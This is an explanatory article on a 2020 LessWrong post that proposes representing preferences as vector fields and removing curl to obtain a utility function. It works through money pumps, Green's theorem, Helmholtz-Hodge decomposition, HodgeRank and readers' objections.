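# "Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent" (Aird and Shovelain, 2020)

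## Utility functions, cyclic preferences and vector fields

*Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* is a 28 January 2020 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, which is for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Michael Aird wrote it for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, based on ideas by Justin Shovelain. They propose drawing an agent's preferences as arrows over possible states of the world, treating rotation in the arrows as inconsistency, and subtracting the rotation to leave an ordinary utility function. Following the proposal requires a little decision theory and vector calculus.

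### Preferences and utility

In decision theory, a preference is a relation between options, and the basic relation is "at least as good as" for a given agent. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

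A utility function gives each option a number, so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A is at least as good as B. When there are finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete and transitive preferences rank the options from worst to best, perhaps with ties, and each option's rank can serve as its number.

These numbers represent only the order of preference. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. Economists call such a function ordinal. A cardinal function also represents the sizes of the gaps, and the usual way to measure these is with lotteries. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is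 then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The distinction matters here because Aird and Shovelain use the length of an arrow to represent the intensity of a preference.

Aird and Shovelain also represent possible situations as points in a state space, with a position on every dimension considered. A plane has infinitely many points, and on an infinite set completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a utility function. The classic counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits to Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic preference, where an agent ranks situations by wealth, for example, and considers security only to break ties. Each level of wealth would need its own interval of utility numbers, and the number line can't fit that many separate intervals. Smooth fields of arrows avoid this problem, but they can still lack a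 utility function if the preferences are cyclic, which is the case that concerns Aird and Shovelain.

Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of cyclic preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and of those two she prefers the sweeter cup. Call the cups A (one lump), B (two) and C (three). She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for her would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) cannot be greater than itself.

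Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are irrational. Larry Temkin, who is among those who defend them, has argued that different features may matter in different comparisons. Speed might decide between the first and second cars, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. John Broome replies that if the context of comparison changes how good a car is for the agent, the description of the option should include that context, which preserves transitivity. The best-known argument against cycles avoids this dispute about meaning and concerns what an agent with cyclic preferences can lose.

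### The money pump

Suppose each switch the coffee drinker favours is worth a little more than one dollar to her. She holds cup A and has $10. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. She prefers three lumps to one, so she accepts and has $9. The dealer next offers B for C and a dollar. She cannot taste the difference and B has less sugar, so she accepts and has $8. Finally, the dealer offers A for B and a dollar, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has the cup she started with and $7. Her preferences have not changed, so the dealer can start again.

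The money pump assumes that the options can be combined with money and that each preferred switch is always worth some payment, whatever trades came before. The *Preferences* entry spells out both assumptions for a stamp collector who pays ten cents a trade. An agent who refuses to pay for anything avoids the pump, but she never acts on her preferences when doing so means giving something up.

She might also escape by thinking ahead. Take Gustafsson's version, in which only the last trade carries a fee, and suppose she knows all three offers in advance. She can see that if she ever holds B, she will pay to get A back. Giving up C for B in the second trade would therefore leave her with A minus the fee, and she prefers C to that. So she makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C without paying anything. Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the standard pump, but shows that it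 fails against a different order of offers. The dealer first asks for a small payment to let her keep A and end the game. If she refuses, he offers to swap her A for B, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap it for C. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So her first choice is between paying to keep A and ending up with B, and she pays, because she prefers A to B even after a small enough fee. Yet she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson blames the structure of her preferences rather than her first choice, which is sensible given what she knows she would do later.

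Suppose an agent does have a utility function, measured in dollars. Switching from A to C is worth u(C) − u(A) to her, switching from C to B is worth u(B) − u(C), and switching from B to A is worth u(A) − u(B). The sum around the loop is always zero because each term is added once and subtracted once. For the coffee drinker, the sum is more than three dollars. A money pump is possible exactly when the sum around some loop is not zero. This arithmetic carries over directly to vector fields.

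### Fields, gradients and potentials

A vector field attaches an arrow to each point of a space. In the plane, it has the form F(x, y) = (P(x, y), Q(x, y)), where P is the arrow's horizontal component and Q is its vertical component. A weather map with wind arrows is a familiar example. When the field represents preferences, the arrow at each state points in the direction the agent wants to move from there, and a longer arrow means a stronger preference.

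One way to get a vector field is to start from a landscape. Let f give each point a height. The gradient of f is the field

∇f = (∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y),

whose components are the slopes of f in the x-direction and the y-direction. Its arrows point straight uphill, and they are longest where the ground is steepest. When a field F is the gradient of some f, mathematicians call f a potential of F. (Physicists put a minus sign in front, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gradient Fields and Exact Differentials* (2007) warns.) If the arrows represent preferences, the potential is the utility function: every arrow points towards higher utility.

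Suppose a coffee drinker with more consistent tastes wants one lump of sugar and one measure of milk. Her field is (1 − x, 1 − y), where x is the amount of sugar and y is the amount of milk. At (0, 0), black unsweetened coffee, her arrow is (1, 1), which points towards more of both. At (3, 1) it is (−2, 0), so she strongly wants less sugar but doesn't want to change the milk. At (1, 1) the arrow is (0, 0).

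To find the potential, integrate the first component with respect to x. This gives f = x − x²/2 + g(y), where g can be any function of y alone. The slope of f in the y-direction is then g′(y), and it has to equal the second component, 1 − y. So g(y) = y − y²/2 plus a constant, and

f(x, y) = x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 + constant.

With the constant set to zero, black coffee has a utility of 0 and the cup with three lumps has a utility of −1. Utility peaks at 1 at the point (1, 1) and falls off equally in every direction. Changing the constant doesn't affect the arrows, because it shifts utility by the same amount everywhere and so leaves every slope unchanged.

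### Circulation and curl

Not every vector field is the gradient of a utility function. To test whether one is, we add up the field's effect along a path. We divide the path into short steps, multiply the length of each step by the component of the field's arrow along it, and add the results. Arrows that point forward along the path contribute positive amounts, arrows that point backward contribute negative amounts, and arrows at right angles to the path contribute zero. As the steps get shorter, the sum approaches the line integral ∫ P dx + Q dy, which is called the circulation when the path is a closed loop.

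For a gradient field, the line integral is the difference in height between the end of the path and its start. In the field (1 − x, 1 − y), take a path that runs along the axis from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). Each leg contributes 1/2, and the total of 1 is the difference in utility between the two cups. The straight diagonal also gives 1. A loop ends where it starts, so its integral is zero, as Strang and Herman show in *Conservative Vector Fields*. This is the same cancelling sum as in the money pump, with very many small trades instead of three.

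The converse holds too. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gradient Fields and Exact Differentials*, a continuous field in the plane has a potential exactly when its circulation is zero on every closed loop. But nobody can check every loop one by one, so it helps to have a test that works point by point. That test is the curl, which in two dimensions is the number

curl F = ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y.

In *Divergence and Curl*, Strang and Herman picture a field as flowing water and the curl at a point as the tendency of a small paddlewheel to spin there. A smooth gradient field has zero curl. Its components P and Q are the slopes of f in the x and y directions, so both terms of the curl are the same mixed second derivative of f, and they cancel.

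A coffee drinker's preferences might follow the field (−y, x), where x and y measure how far a cup departs from her usual sugar and milk. When the coffee is sweeter than usual, at (1, 0), she wants more milk. When it is milkier, at (0, 1), she wants less sugar. At (−1, 0) she wants less milk, and at (0, −1) she wants more sugar, which takes her back to where she began. The curl is 1 − (−1) = 2 at every point.

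The field's circulation round the unit circle is 2π. A point moving anticlockwise, with position (cos t, sin t) at time t, travels in the direction (−sin t, cos t), which is exactly the field's arrow at that point. The push along the path is therefore 1 throughout, and it adds up to 2π over a full turn, from t = 0 to 2π. (LibreTexts' *Line Integrals* works the upper half of the circle and gets π.) If a potential existed, its height would have to rise by 2π on every lap and yet be the same on each return to the starting point. Trying to construct one also fails. Integrating −y with respect to x gives f = −xy + g(y). The y-slope of this must equal x, which requires g′(y) = 2x, but g is a function of y alone, so its slope cannot depend on x.

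If the arrows measure dollars per unit of movement, the drinker would pay up to 2π dollars, about $6.28, for a lap that changes nothing. A dealer can also sell her the lap as four straight trades, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), then to (−1, 0), to (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). Each trade is worth exactly one dollar to her, so the dealer can use her as a money pump by charging just under a dollar for each.

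By Green's theorem, the circulation round a loop equals the curl summed over the area inside it (OpenStax's *Green's Theorem* gives the full statement). The curl here is 2, so the circulation is 2 × π = 2π round the unit circle, which has area π, and 2 × 2 = 4 round the square with the four trades, which has area 2. The curl at a point is therefore, in effect, the circulation per unit of area round a very small loop there.

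Curl can be nonzero even when an agent's ranking of states contains no cycle, because curl depends on the lengths of the arrows as well as their directions. Strang and Herman include the field (y, 0), in which all arrows are parallel to the x-axis. Above that axis every arrow points right, which agrees with the ranking "more x is better", but the curl is −1 because the arrows grow longer as y increases. An agent with these preferences would pay $2 to move one unit right along the line y = 2, and would need only $1 in compensation to move back along y = 1. She is indifferent to moves up and down, so a dealer could gain up to $1 per lap from her. The inconsistency is in the strength of her preferences. Dividing each arrow by y gives the field (1, 0), which has the potential x.

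The other caution is that zero curl guarantees a potential if the field is defined over the whole plane, but may not if the field is undefined somewhere. The MIT notes give the example of (−y, x) divided by x² + y², which is undefined at the origin. Its curl is zero at every other point, but its circulation round the unit circle is 2π. Similarly, if a state space has an impossible region in the middle, the curl could be zero at every possible state and still allow a money pump round that region.

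### The integrability problem

Economists had long asked a similar question about when one can derive a utility function from a consumer's observed demand. They call this the integrability problem. According to the HET Website, an online history of economic thought, Antonelli was probably the first to pose it, and the mathematician Vito Volterra raised it again some twenty years later in a review of Pareto's *Manuale*. The data are a demand function, which gives the basket of goods a consumer buys at each set of prices and each income. Border (2003), in *The "Integrability Problem"*, presents a general answer by Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa, whose central condition is a symmetry. If the price of tea rises slightly and the consumer receives just enough extra income to afford her old basket, her demand for coffee changes at some rate. Her demand for tea must change at the same rate when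 the price of coffee rises and she is compensated in the same way, and likewise for every other pair of goods. Like zero curl, this is an equality between cross-effects, and it allows one to solve the differential equations from which the utility function comes. Hurwicz and Uzawa also require that the consumer spend her whole budget, that demand be differentiable and not react too strongly to income, and that the compensated responses satisfy a sign condition. This last condition implies, among other things, that a compensated rise in a good's price never increases demand for that good.

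## What the post proposed in January 2020

The agent whose preferences are visualised could be an AI, a person, a community or humanity as a whole. In a note at the top of the post, Aird expresses high confidence in the core ideas at an abstract level, but calls the claims about their usefulness and mathematical implementation more speculative. Aird was new to many of the concepts and hoped readers would offer corrections.

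### From arrows to a utility function

The first example is an agent who cares about wealth, on the horizontal axis, and security, on the vertical axis. Every arrow points at least slightly up and to the right, so she always wants more of both. The arrows are longest near the horizontal axis, where security is low and her preferences are most intense. As security rises, she cares more about wealth relative to security, so the arrows tilt towards the horizontal. Aird found the equations by trial and error, aiming for roughly the right shape. A simpler field with the same features is (1, 1/y), where y is security. Its arrow is (1, 2) at y = 1/2, (1, 1) at y = 1 and (1, 1/4) at y = 4.

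People don't always want what would make them happy. They may be mistaken, or their motivation and their sense of reward may come from separate systems. Aird therefore draws a second field over the first, with arrows pointing towards the changes that would make the agent happier. In the example, the two sets of arrows diverge as wealth and security grow, because security matters increasingly to her happiness and her preferences don't reflect this. If her preferences follow (1, 1/y) and her happiness follows (1, y), for example, the arrows coincide at y = 1. At y = 4, the preference arrow rises only 14 degrees above the horizontal and the happiness arrow rises 76 degrees, so she mainly pursues wealth when security would add far more to her happiness. The same overlay could compare the changes an agent expects with the changes that are likely.

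Comparing the lengths of vectors across two fields is harder than comparing their directions. Aird likens this to comparing utilities between different people, although both fields here belong to one agent, which may matter.

If the preference field (P, Q) has no curl, the utility function f is the solution of two differential equations, ∂f/∂x = P and ∂f/∂y = Q. Aird gave such pairs of equations to a Wolfram solver and checked each answer by taking its gradient. For (1, 1/y) the solution is

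f(x, y) = x + ln y + constant,

so each doubling of security is worth about 0.69 units of wealth to the agent. When a field has curl, the solver finds no solution.

Aird sets the constant aside because utility functions are unique only up to positive affine transformations, so one may add a constant or multiply by a positive number. But if the arrows have definite lengths, only the constant can be chosen freely, since doubling f would double every arrow's length. The interpretation of curl depends a good deal on how much these lengths mean.

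### Alice's cars

The available data are a person's preferences at only a few points in the field, for example how much more wealth and security she wanted when she had $10,000 in savings and a security level of four out of five. Aird and Shovelain suggested extending the field from such points much as one fits a regression line, staying close to the data without overfitting, but they knew of no precise method for doing so.

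The post's example is Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Aird plots the cars by weight and consumer-rated sportiness, assumes that nothing else influenced her preferences, and draws an arrow from each car to the one she prefers to it. A plausible vector field drawn through these arrows predicts her preferences about cars she has never considered. For example, it predicts that she would want a heavier and sportier car if she had one of about 2,000 pounds with a sportiness of 55, but a heavier and less sporty car if she had a 6,000-pound one of the same sportiness. Aird acknowledges that many other fields would fit the arrows about as well and make different predictions.

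Alice's preferences provide less information than the picture suggests. Four cars make six pairs, and her circle of preferences covers only four of them. Her arrows have directions but no meaningful lengths, because Aird assumes we don't know how strongly she prefers one car to another. Preferring one car to another also doesn't imply wanting a small change in that direction. Someone may want to swap a hatchback for a van without wanting a slightly heavier hatchback. Alice's choice of A over B fits any field whose total push along the path from B to A is positive, even if the arrow at B points elsewhere.

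In the comments, DanielV argued that Alice's preferences may be circular because of how she is asked. Choosing between pairs of cars can produce a cycle, but if she ranks all four at once, her answer cannot be cyclic and a gradient will fit it. Charlie Steiner replied that nobody can rank all the states of the universe, and that the problem is in a sense inescapable because even the questions "what do you think about A?" and "what do you think about B?" bring different criteria to mind. DanielV answered that people can at least rank the options they would seriously consider, and that the question should match the choice, so if Alice would really be choosing among four cars, she should be asked about all four together.

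Aird agreed that the objection was important but had no great solution. It is hard to answer within the proposal, because subtracting a rotation caused by the survey questions would treat a fault in the survey as a fault in Alice's preferences.

DanielV also proposed testing a fitted field by checking that the agent has no wish to switch where the arrow has zero length. This matters because her choices among the cars on offer may reveal little about the car she would ideally like.

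Steiner also worried that the state space might not include the good outcomes, because keeping the universe in one state for ever would be boring, even if it were the best state. Another reader suggested letting each point stand for a sequence of states, but Steiner doubted that people could judge such sequences, since they think in high-level descriptions of limited size. Aird raised the broader problem that the space can omit dimensions that matter. For example, Alice probably cares about safety, cost and fuel efficiency too, so she might dislike most cars that have her ideal weight and sportiness. One can add dimensions, including one for variety, but Aird still thought it a serious problem that important ones are so easy to miss.

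A missing dimension can even produce curl in the data of a consistent agent. Suppose a driver values comfort in proportion to the hours she drives, so that her utility is u = xz, where x is comfort and z is hours per day. A survey records comfort and the car's weight, y, but not her hours, and she happened to drive heavier cars when she drove more, so that z = y on every occasion. An extra unit of comfort is worth z to her and extra weight is worth nothing, so the survey yields the field (y, 0), whose curl is −1. Yet a dealer could not exploit her, because on any given day her hours are the same for every trade, and she asks as much for giving up a unit of comfort as she would pay to gain it.

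### Removing the rotation

Aird and Shovelain used a vector field to make strong inconsistencies in preferences visible as swirls and to measure them at each point by the curl. They wanted a procedure that would remove the curl "while making a minimum of changes", leaving a consistent field with a utility function. They had not implemented one, but expected to get it from the Helmholtz theorem, which splits a smooth field into a curl-free part and a part without sources or sinks.

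Aird and Shovelain name two uses in AI alignment. One is to extract a consistent "core" from inconsistent human preferences, so that the resulting utility function can inform an AI's decisions. The other is for an AI's engineers, or the AI itself, to repair its inconsistent preferences. They compare the consistent field to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The likeness is limited, since subtracting curl only settles conflicts among the preferences an agent already has, without adding knowledge or reflection.

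Aird and Shovelain leave open whether the methods work in more dimensions, and on graphs of states that have no ordinary geometry. They ask for a rigorous way to extend a field from a few arrows, and for confirmation that curl can be removed as they hope. They also ask what the ideas imply for preference utilitarianism, the view that acts are right insofar as they satisfy preferences, and whether curl differs in any relevant way from intransitivity, inconsistency, irrationality and incoherence.

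### Curl and circular preferences

Curl and intransitivity are different, but circular preferences always imply nonzero curl somewhere. If Alice gains from each of the four trades in her loop, the field's line integral along each trade is positive, so the circulation around the whole loop is positive too. By Green's theorem, the curl must then be nonzero somewhere inside the loop.

A field can have curl even when the agent's preferences don't run in a circle, as the field (y, 0) showed earlier. Above the horizontal axis, its agent always wants more x. A dealer can still profit from her, because she would pay $2 to move right at y = 2 and accept $1 to move back at y = 1. Curl therefore detects inconsistent strengths of preference, a wider class than circular orderings. Aird says the concept applies to preferences that don't simply "chase each other around in circles", but gives no example.

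*Information Geometry of Bounded Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to preferences among lotteries. Its "preference curvature" measures how much the value of a change depends on the path taken, and the total curvature inside a loop determines the loss accumulated by going around it.

The same gap appears when the options are separate items. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, combine a consistent set of preferences with a cyclic one. In the consistent set, item 1 beats item 2 by 1, item 2 beats item 3 by 1, and item 1 beats item 3 by 2. In the cyclic set, item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, each by 1. When the two sets are added with equal weight, item 1 beats item 2 by 2, item 2 beats item 3 by 2, and item 1 beats item 3 by 1. The ranking is still 1, 2, 3, but the margins are inconsistent,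 because the first two add up to 4 and the third is 1. If the margins are in dollars, someone who holds item 3 will pay $2 for item 2 and $2 more for item 1, then accept $1 to go back to item 3, losing $3. The ranking becomes circular only when the cyclic set has more than twice the weight of the consistent one.

*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) gives a general result for two goods. Hosoya's consumer attaches a subjective value to each good, and these values, which depend on what she already has, form a vector field. With two goods, she can never travel round a closed path and find every step an improvement, provided that the vectors vary continuously, have no negative components and are never zero. If the field is also smooth, multiplying each vector by a suitable positive number turns the field into the gradient of a utility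 function. Both results hold even if the original field has non-zero curl.

The wealth-and-security agent meets the condition on directions, since her arrows always point up and to the right. Suppose her field is (1, x/y), so that she cares more about security the richer she is. Its curl is 1/y, so it has no potential. But dividing each arrow by x gives (1/x, 1/y), the gradient of ln x + ln y, which ranks her situations by the product of wealth and security. A dealer who trades small amounts of wealth for security, or the reverse, cannot pump her, because every trade she accepts raises this product and she never returns to the same level of security with less wealth. To exploit the curl, the dealer would have to take something else from her, such as her free time. Alice's swirling field falls outside Hosoya's result because some of its arrows have negative components.

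In the 1890s, Vilfredo Pareto drew the underlying distinction between utility as a measurable quantity and utility as a mere ordering. According to Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, Pareto used a different condition for each. Adding measurable marginal utilities into a total that doesn't depend on the path requires equal cross-derivatives, or zero curl, but ordering bundles of two goods doesn't. The economists George Stigler and John Chipman later faulted Pareto for demanding this condition in the two-good case. Suda replies that Pareto was dealing with measurable utility at that point, and stated the ordinal case correctly later in the same series.

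With three or more goods, even a consistent ordering requires a condition on the derivatives. For a smooth field (P, Q, R) over goods x, y and z, Hosoya's condition is

P(∂Q/∂z − ∂R/∂y) + Q(∂R/∂x − ∂P/∂z) + R(∂P/∂y − ∂Q/∂x) = 0.

If the third good is money, each dollar is always worth one dollar to the agent (so R = 1), and P and Q don't depend on how much money she has, then the expression reduces to ∂P/∂y − ∂Q/∂x. This is the curl of the original field with its sign reversed. So when money counts as part of the state, nonzero curl does imply a circular ordering.

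For example, the agent with the field (y, 0) pays $1.90 to move right at y = 2, accepts a cent to move down, accepts $1.10 to move left at y = 1, and accepts another cent to move up. She prefers the result of each step to what she had before, yet she ends in her original position with 78 cents less. She would also prefer to have the 78 cents back, which would return her to exactly where she started, so her preferences are circular. Paul Samuelson called a consumer who fails the three-good condition "easily cheated", because a series of acceptable trades can leave her with less of everything.

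Hosoya also proves that, with three or more goods, the fields that meet this condition are rare, in that they form a nowhere dense set among all the fields considered. Adding the dimensions that Steiner and Aird worried about leaving out therefore makes a consistent ordering a much stronger assumption. In two dimensions, by contrast, some agents with curl can be made consistent by changing only the lengths of their arrows. A "minimum of changes" could mean preserving the arrows' directions or altering the arrows as little as possible overall, and these can give different utility functions.

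## Removing the curl: corrections and objections from readers

Aird and Shovelain took their statement of the Helmholtz theorem from Wikipedia. Under this theorem, any vector field in three dimensions can be split into a curl-free part and a part with zero divergence, provided the field is smooth enough and its arrows shrink rapidly towards zero far from the origin. They planned to keep the curl-free part. Divergence is the net flow out of a point, which in two dimensions is ∂P/∂x + ∂Q/∂y. It is negative where arrows converge, as they do around a favourite cup of coffee. Aird and Shovelain had not yet implemented the method, but they thought it should work in up to three dimensions and that a higher-dimensional version probably existed.

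The decay condition is a poor fit for preferences. As Bhatia, Norgard and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition*, a survey of the subject, the potential at a point x is

D(x) = −(1/4π) ∫ div V(x′) / |x − x′| dx′,

a sum of contributions from the divergence everywhere in space. The field has to vanish at infinity to ensure that this sum converges. But an agent with the field (1, 1/y), who always wants more wealth and more security, has arrows at least one unit long however rich she becomes. The obvious remedy is to consider only a bounded region of states, and then the choice of region starts to matter.

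### The closest utility function

In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy gave a version for spaces of any dimension, including curved ones. Given a preference field V, choose the function U that minimises

∫ |∇U − V|²,

the total squared difference between the gradient of U and the original arrows. This gives "a minimum of changes" a definite meaning.

Suppose U is the best choice, and add to it a small multiple of any other function h. The integral cannot fall, whether the multiple is positive or negative, so ∫ ∇h · (∇U − V) must be zero. Integration by parts turns this into one condition inside the region and another on its edge:

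ΔU = div V inside, and ∇U · n = V · n on the edge.

Here ΔU, the Laplacian of U, is the divergence of its gradient, and n points straight out of the region. Kosoy gave the first condition and added that it needs "appropriate boundary conditions". The second is the boundary condition that follows from least squares if U can take any value at the edge. Together they mean that the discarded arrows have no sources or sinks and run parallel to the edge where they meet it. The solution is unique up to a constant. In their survey, Bhatia and colleagues present this pair of equations as a standard way to decompose a field on a bounded region.

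The closest utility function can introduce preferences that the agent never had. For example, on a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 2), the field (y, 0) describes an agent that wants more x and is indifferent to y. The closest utility function by least squares is U = x(y + 2)/2, which has arrows ((y + 2)/2, x/2). The repaired agent therefore wants more y where x is positive and less y where x is negative. The utility function 2x would keep the direction of every arrow, but its average squared change is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for the least-squares solution.

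Another reader pointed out that a field without curl may have no utility function if the state space has a hole, and gave the same example as the MIT notes, (−y, x)/(x² + y²). Aird had suspected a problem of this kind, and a footnote says the post may conflate "conservative", "irrotational" and "curl-free". The reader suggested that "conservative", which requires zero circulation around every loop, might be the better concept.

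A procedure that only removes curl would leave this field and its money pump unchanged. Kosoy's version removes the money pump. On a ring between two circles around the origin, the field has zero divergence and runs parallel to both edges, so the best U is constant and least squares discards the whole field. Fields with neither curl nor divergence are called harmonic, and they also cause problems when the region has no hole.

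### Where the region ends

Let x and y measure how far a cup of coffee departs from the drinker's usual sugar and milk, and add two of the earlier fields, (1 − x, 1 − y) and (−y, x). The sum is

V = (1 − x − y, 1 + x − y).

If she follows these arrows, she spirals anticlockwise towards (0, 1), the only point where the arrow has zero length.

Suppose the states form a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 0). The rotation (−y, x) runs along the edge of this disc, so least squares discards exactly that part of V. This leaves (1 − x, 1 − y), and utility peaks at (1, 1). If the disc is centred at (0, 1) instead, the rotation along its edge is (1 − y, x). Subtracting that from V leaves (−x, 1 − y), and utility peaks at (0, 1).

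Her preferences are the same in both calculations; only the range of cups has changed. An AI that served her the best cup according to the first utility function would bring her (1, 1). Her arrow there is (−1, 1), so she would ask for less sugar and more milk.

The two utility functions differ by x plus a constant, which is a harmonic function (its Laplacian is zero). Tomoharu Suda (2019), in *Construction of Lyapunov Functions Using Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition*, notes that adding any harmonic function to the potential and adjusting the other part to compensate gives another valid decomposition. The boundary condition selects one of these decompositions. The effect is well known in the study of fluids. Bhatia, Pascucci and Bremer (2014), in *The Natural Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition for Open-Boundary Flow Analysis*, show the same flow decomposing into markedly different parts on differently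 shaped regions.

Their remedy is to compute only the part of the field that comes from divergence and rotation inside the region, and to attribute the rest to outside influences. That makes sense for a stretch of ocean, but it does not help the coffee drinker, because utility would peak at the centre of whichever disc was chosen. On the first disc, for example, the gradient part is (−x, −y), with a constant arrow (1, 1) left over, so utility peaks at (0, 0).

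Suda, who writes about dynamical systems, chooses the potential according to where the arrows lead. If a field has a resting point with negative divergence, some decomposition has a potential with its extremum there. Under a further condition, which V meets, an agent who follows her arrows near that point steadily gains utility. For V, this selects the utility function that peaks at (0, 1). Under the other utility function, an agent who starts at (1, 1) and follows her arrows falls in utility from 1 to 1/2.

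On the disc around (0, 0), the average squared change to the arrows is 3 for Suda's choice and 2 for the least-squares solution. Changing the arrows as little as possible and respecting where the agent would end up are different aims, and Aird and Shovelain specified only the first. Suda's approach also doesn't work for a pure rotation such as (−y, x), which has zero divergence at its resting point.

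The least-squares fit also depends on units. Let x be lumps of sugar and y measures of milk. For the field (−y, x) on a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the best-fitting utility function is constant. If sugar is recorded in half-lumps instead, each unit is worth half as much to the drinker, so the sugar component of every arrow halves and squared errors in that component count a quarter as much. The best fit is then 0.6xy, with x still in lumps, which means she likes extra milk in sweeter coffee. Kosoy's version assumes a space where lengths and angles already have meaning, but there is no natural way to convert between lumps of sugar and measures of milk, or between a car's weight and its sportiness.

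### Comparisons on a graph

The example of Alice's cars could avoid some of these problems, because her data compare four separate items and nobody has to invent arrows for the space between them. Two readers, FactorialCode and cousin_it, suggested using the Hodge decomposition of flows on a graph for data of this kind. Each option is a node, and each comparison is an edge with a number for the strength of preference. The decomposition splits these numbers into a gradient part, in which each number is the difference between two options' scores, and a cyclic part, in which every option's wins and losses cancel.

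cousin_it explained it by starting from a single preference. Suppose there are four options, A beats B by 1, and every other pair is a tie. The decomposition gives A a score of 1/4, B a score of −1/4 and the other two a score of zero. In the gradient part, then, A beats B by 1/2 and the other two by 1/4 each, and each of those beats B by 1/4. In the remainder, A beats B by 1/2 but loses to each of the other two by 1/4, so its wins and losses cancel. Any set of comparisons is a sum of single ones, so one can add up the scores.

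Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, had already turned this into a ranking method, HodgeRank. They wanted to rank items from large and patchy data, such as the film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition, where 99% of the possible ratings were missing. HodgeRank finds the scores s that minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²,

where Yᵢⱼ is the average strength of preference for i over j and wᵢⱼ is the number of people who compared them. This is Kosoy's least-squares problem with edges in place of points. It is quick to solve, and a pair that nobody compared has a weight of zero and doesn't affect the result.

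If all four preferences in Alice's loop have a strength of 1, they are entirely cyclic, and all four cars tie. If her preference for A over B instead has a strength of 3, the strengths around the loop add up to 6. HodgeRank spreads this total evenly over the four edges, so the cyclic part is 1.5 on each.

| Alice's preference | Strength | Cyclic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
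| B over C | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C over D | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| D over A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The scores are 0.75 for A, 0.25 for D, −0.25 for C and −0.75 for B. The ranking is therefore A, D, C, B, which reverses three of Alice's four stated preferences.

It is hard to call that a minimum of changes, because the ranking A, B, C, D would reverse only Alice's preference for D over A. This ranking is also nearly as good by HodgeRank's measure, the sum of squared changes. That sum is 9 for the changes in the table, and just over 10 if A beats B by 1 and B, C and D are almost tied in that order. Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up absolute changes, which is less sensitive to outliers. The smallest possible total for Alice is then 6, and many rankings achieve it, including the two above. A third option is to count the reversed preferences, an edit-distance approach that niplav (2023) later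 compared with the Hodge decomposition.

HodgeRank does provide a measure of how far to trust its ranking, which Jiang and colleagues call a "certificate of reliability". The squares of Alice's strengths add up to 12, of which the cyclic part accounts for 9 and the scores for 3. By their standard, data with such a large cyclic part have no reasonable overall ranking. An engineer using the method to repair preferences would do well to check the size of the cyclic part before using the scores.

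Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into a curl part and a harmonic part. The curl part consists of inconsistencies within triangles, which are sets of three options where someone has compared all three pairs. The harmonic part consists of inconsistencies around longer loops, with none within any triangle. Alice never compared A with C or B with D, so her data contain no triangles. By this definition, the inconsistency in the post's main example of curl is entirely harmonic, like the field round the hole. If she also compared A with C, her loop would split into two triangles and the harmonic part would become curl.

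The missing comparisons also affect her ranking. Recording them as ties, as in cousin_it's example, gives scores of 0.5 for A, zero for C and D, and −0.5 for B. C and D then tie only because the missing comparisons were treated as indifference.

A ranking can still be useful when the cyclic part is large. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then local, and the ranking is reliable for items far apart in it. This is probably the best case for extracting a consistent "core" from someone's preferences, although the core would be a coarse ranking rather than a full utility function.

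### Whether to remove it at all

Cycles are not necessarily errors. Jiang and colleagues point out that they can be inherent in the preferences of a group, or of one person who judges by several criteria. Some of the post's readers went further and questioned the aim of removing curl.

Linda Linsefors had independently had a similar idea, as Aird and Shovelain acknowledge, but disagreed about how to use it. If the points are states of the world, she would keep the curl, because it is "completely valid" to want to move along a particular path, even a circle or, more likely, a spiral. If the points are whole histories of the world, she thought circular preferences are inconsistent and the curl should be removed, but she wondered what the vector field would be in that case. She thought of values as arrows because her wants seem to give her a direction to move in, and she doubted that she has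 global values behind them. She cares only about being happy again when she is sad, but about truth and other people's well-being when she is happy.

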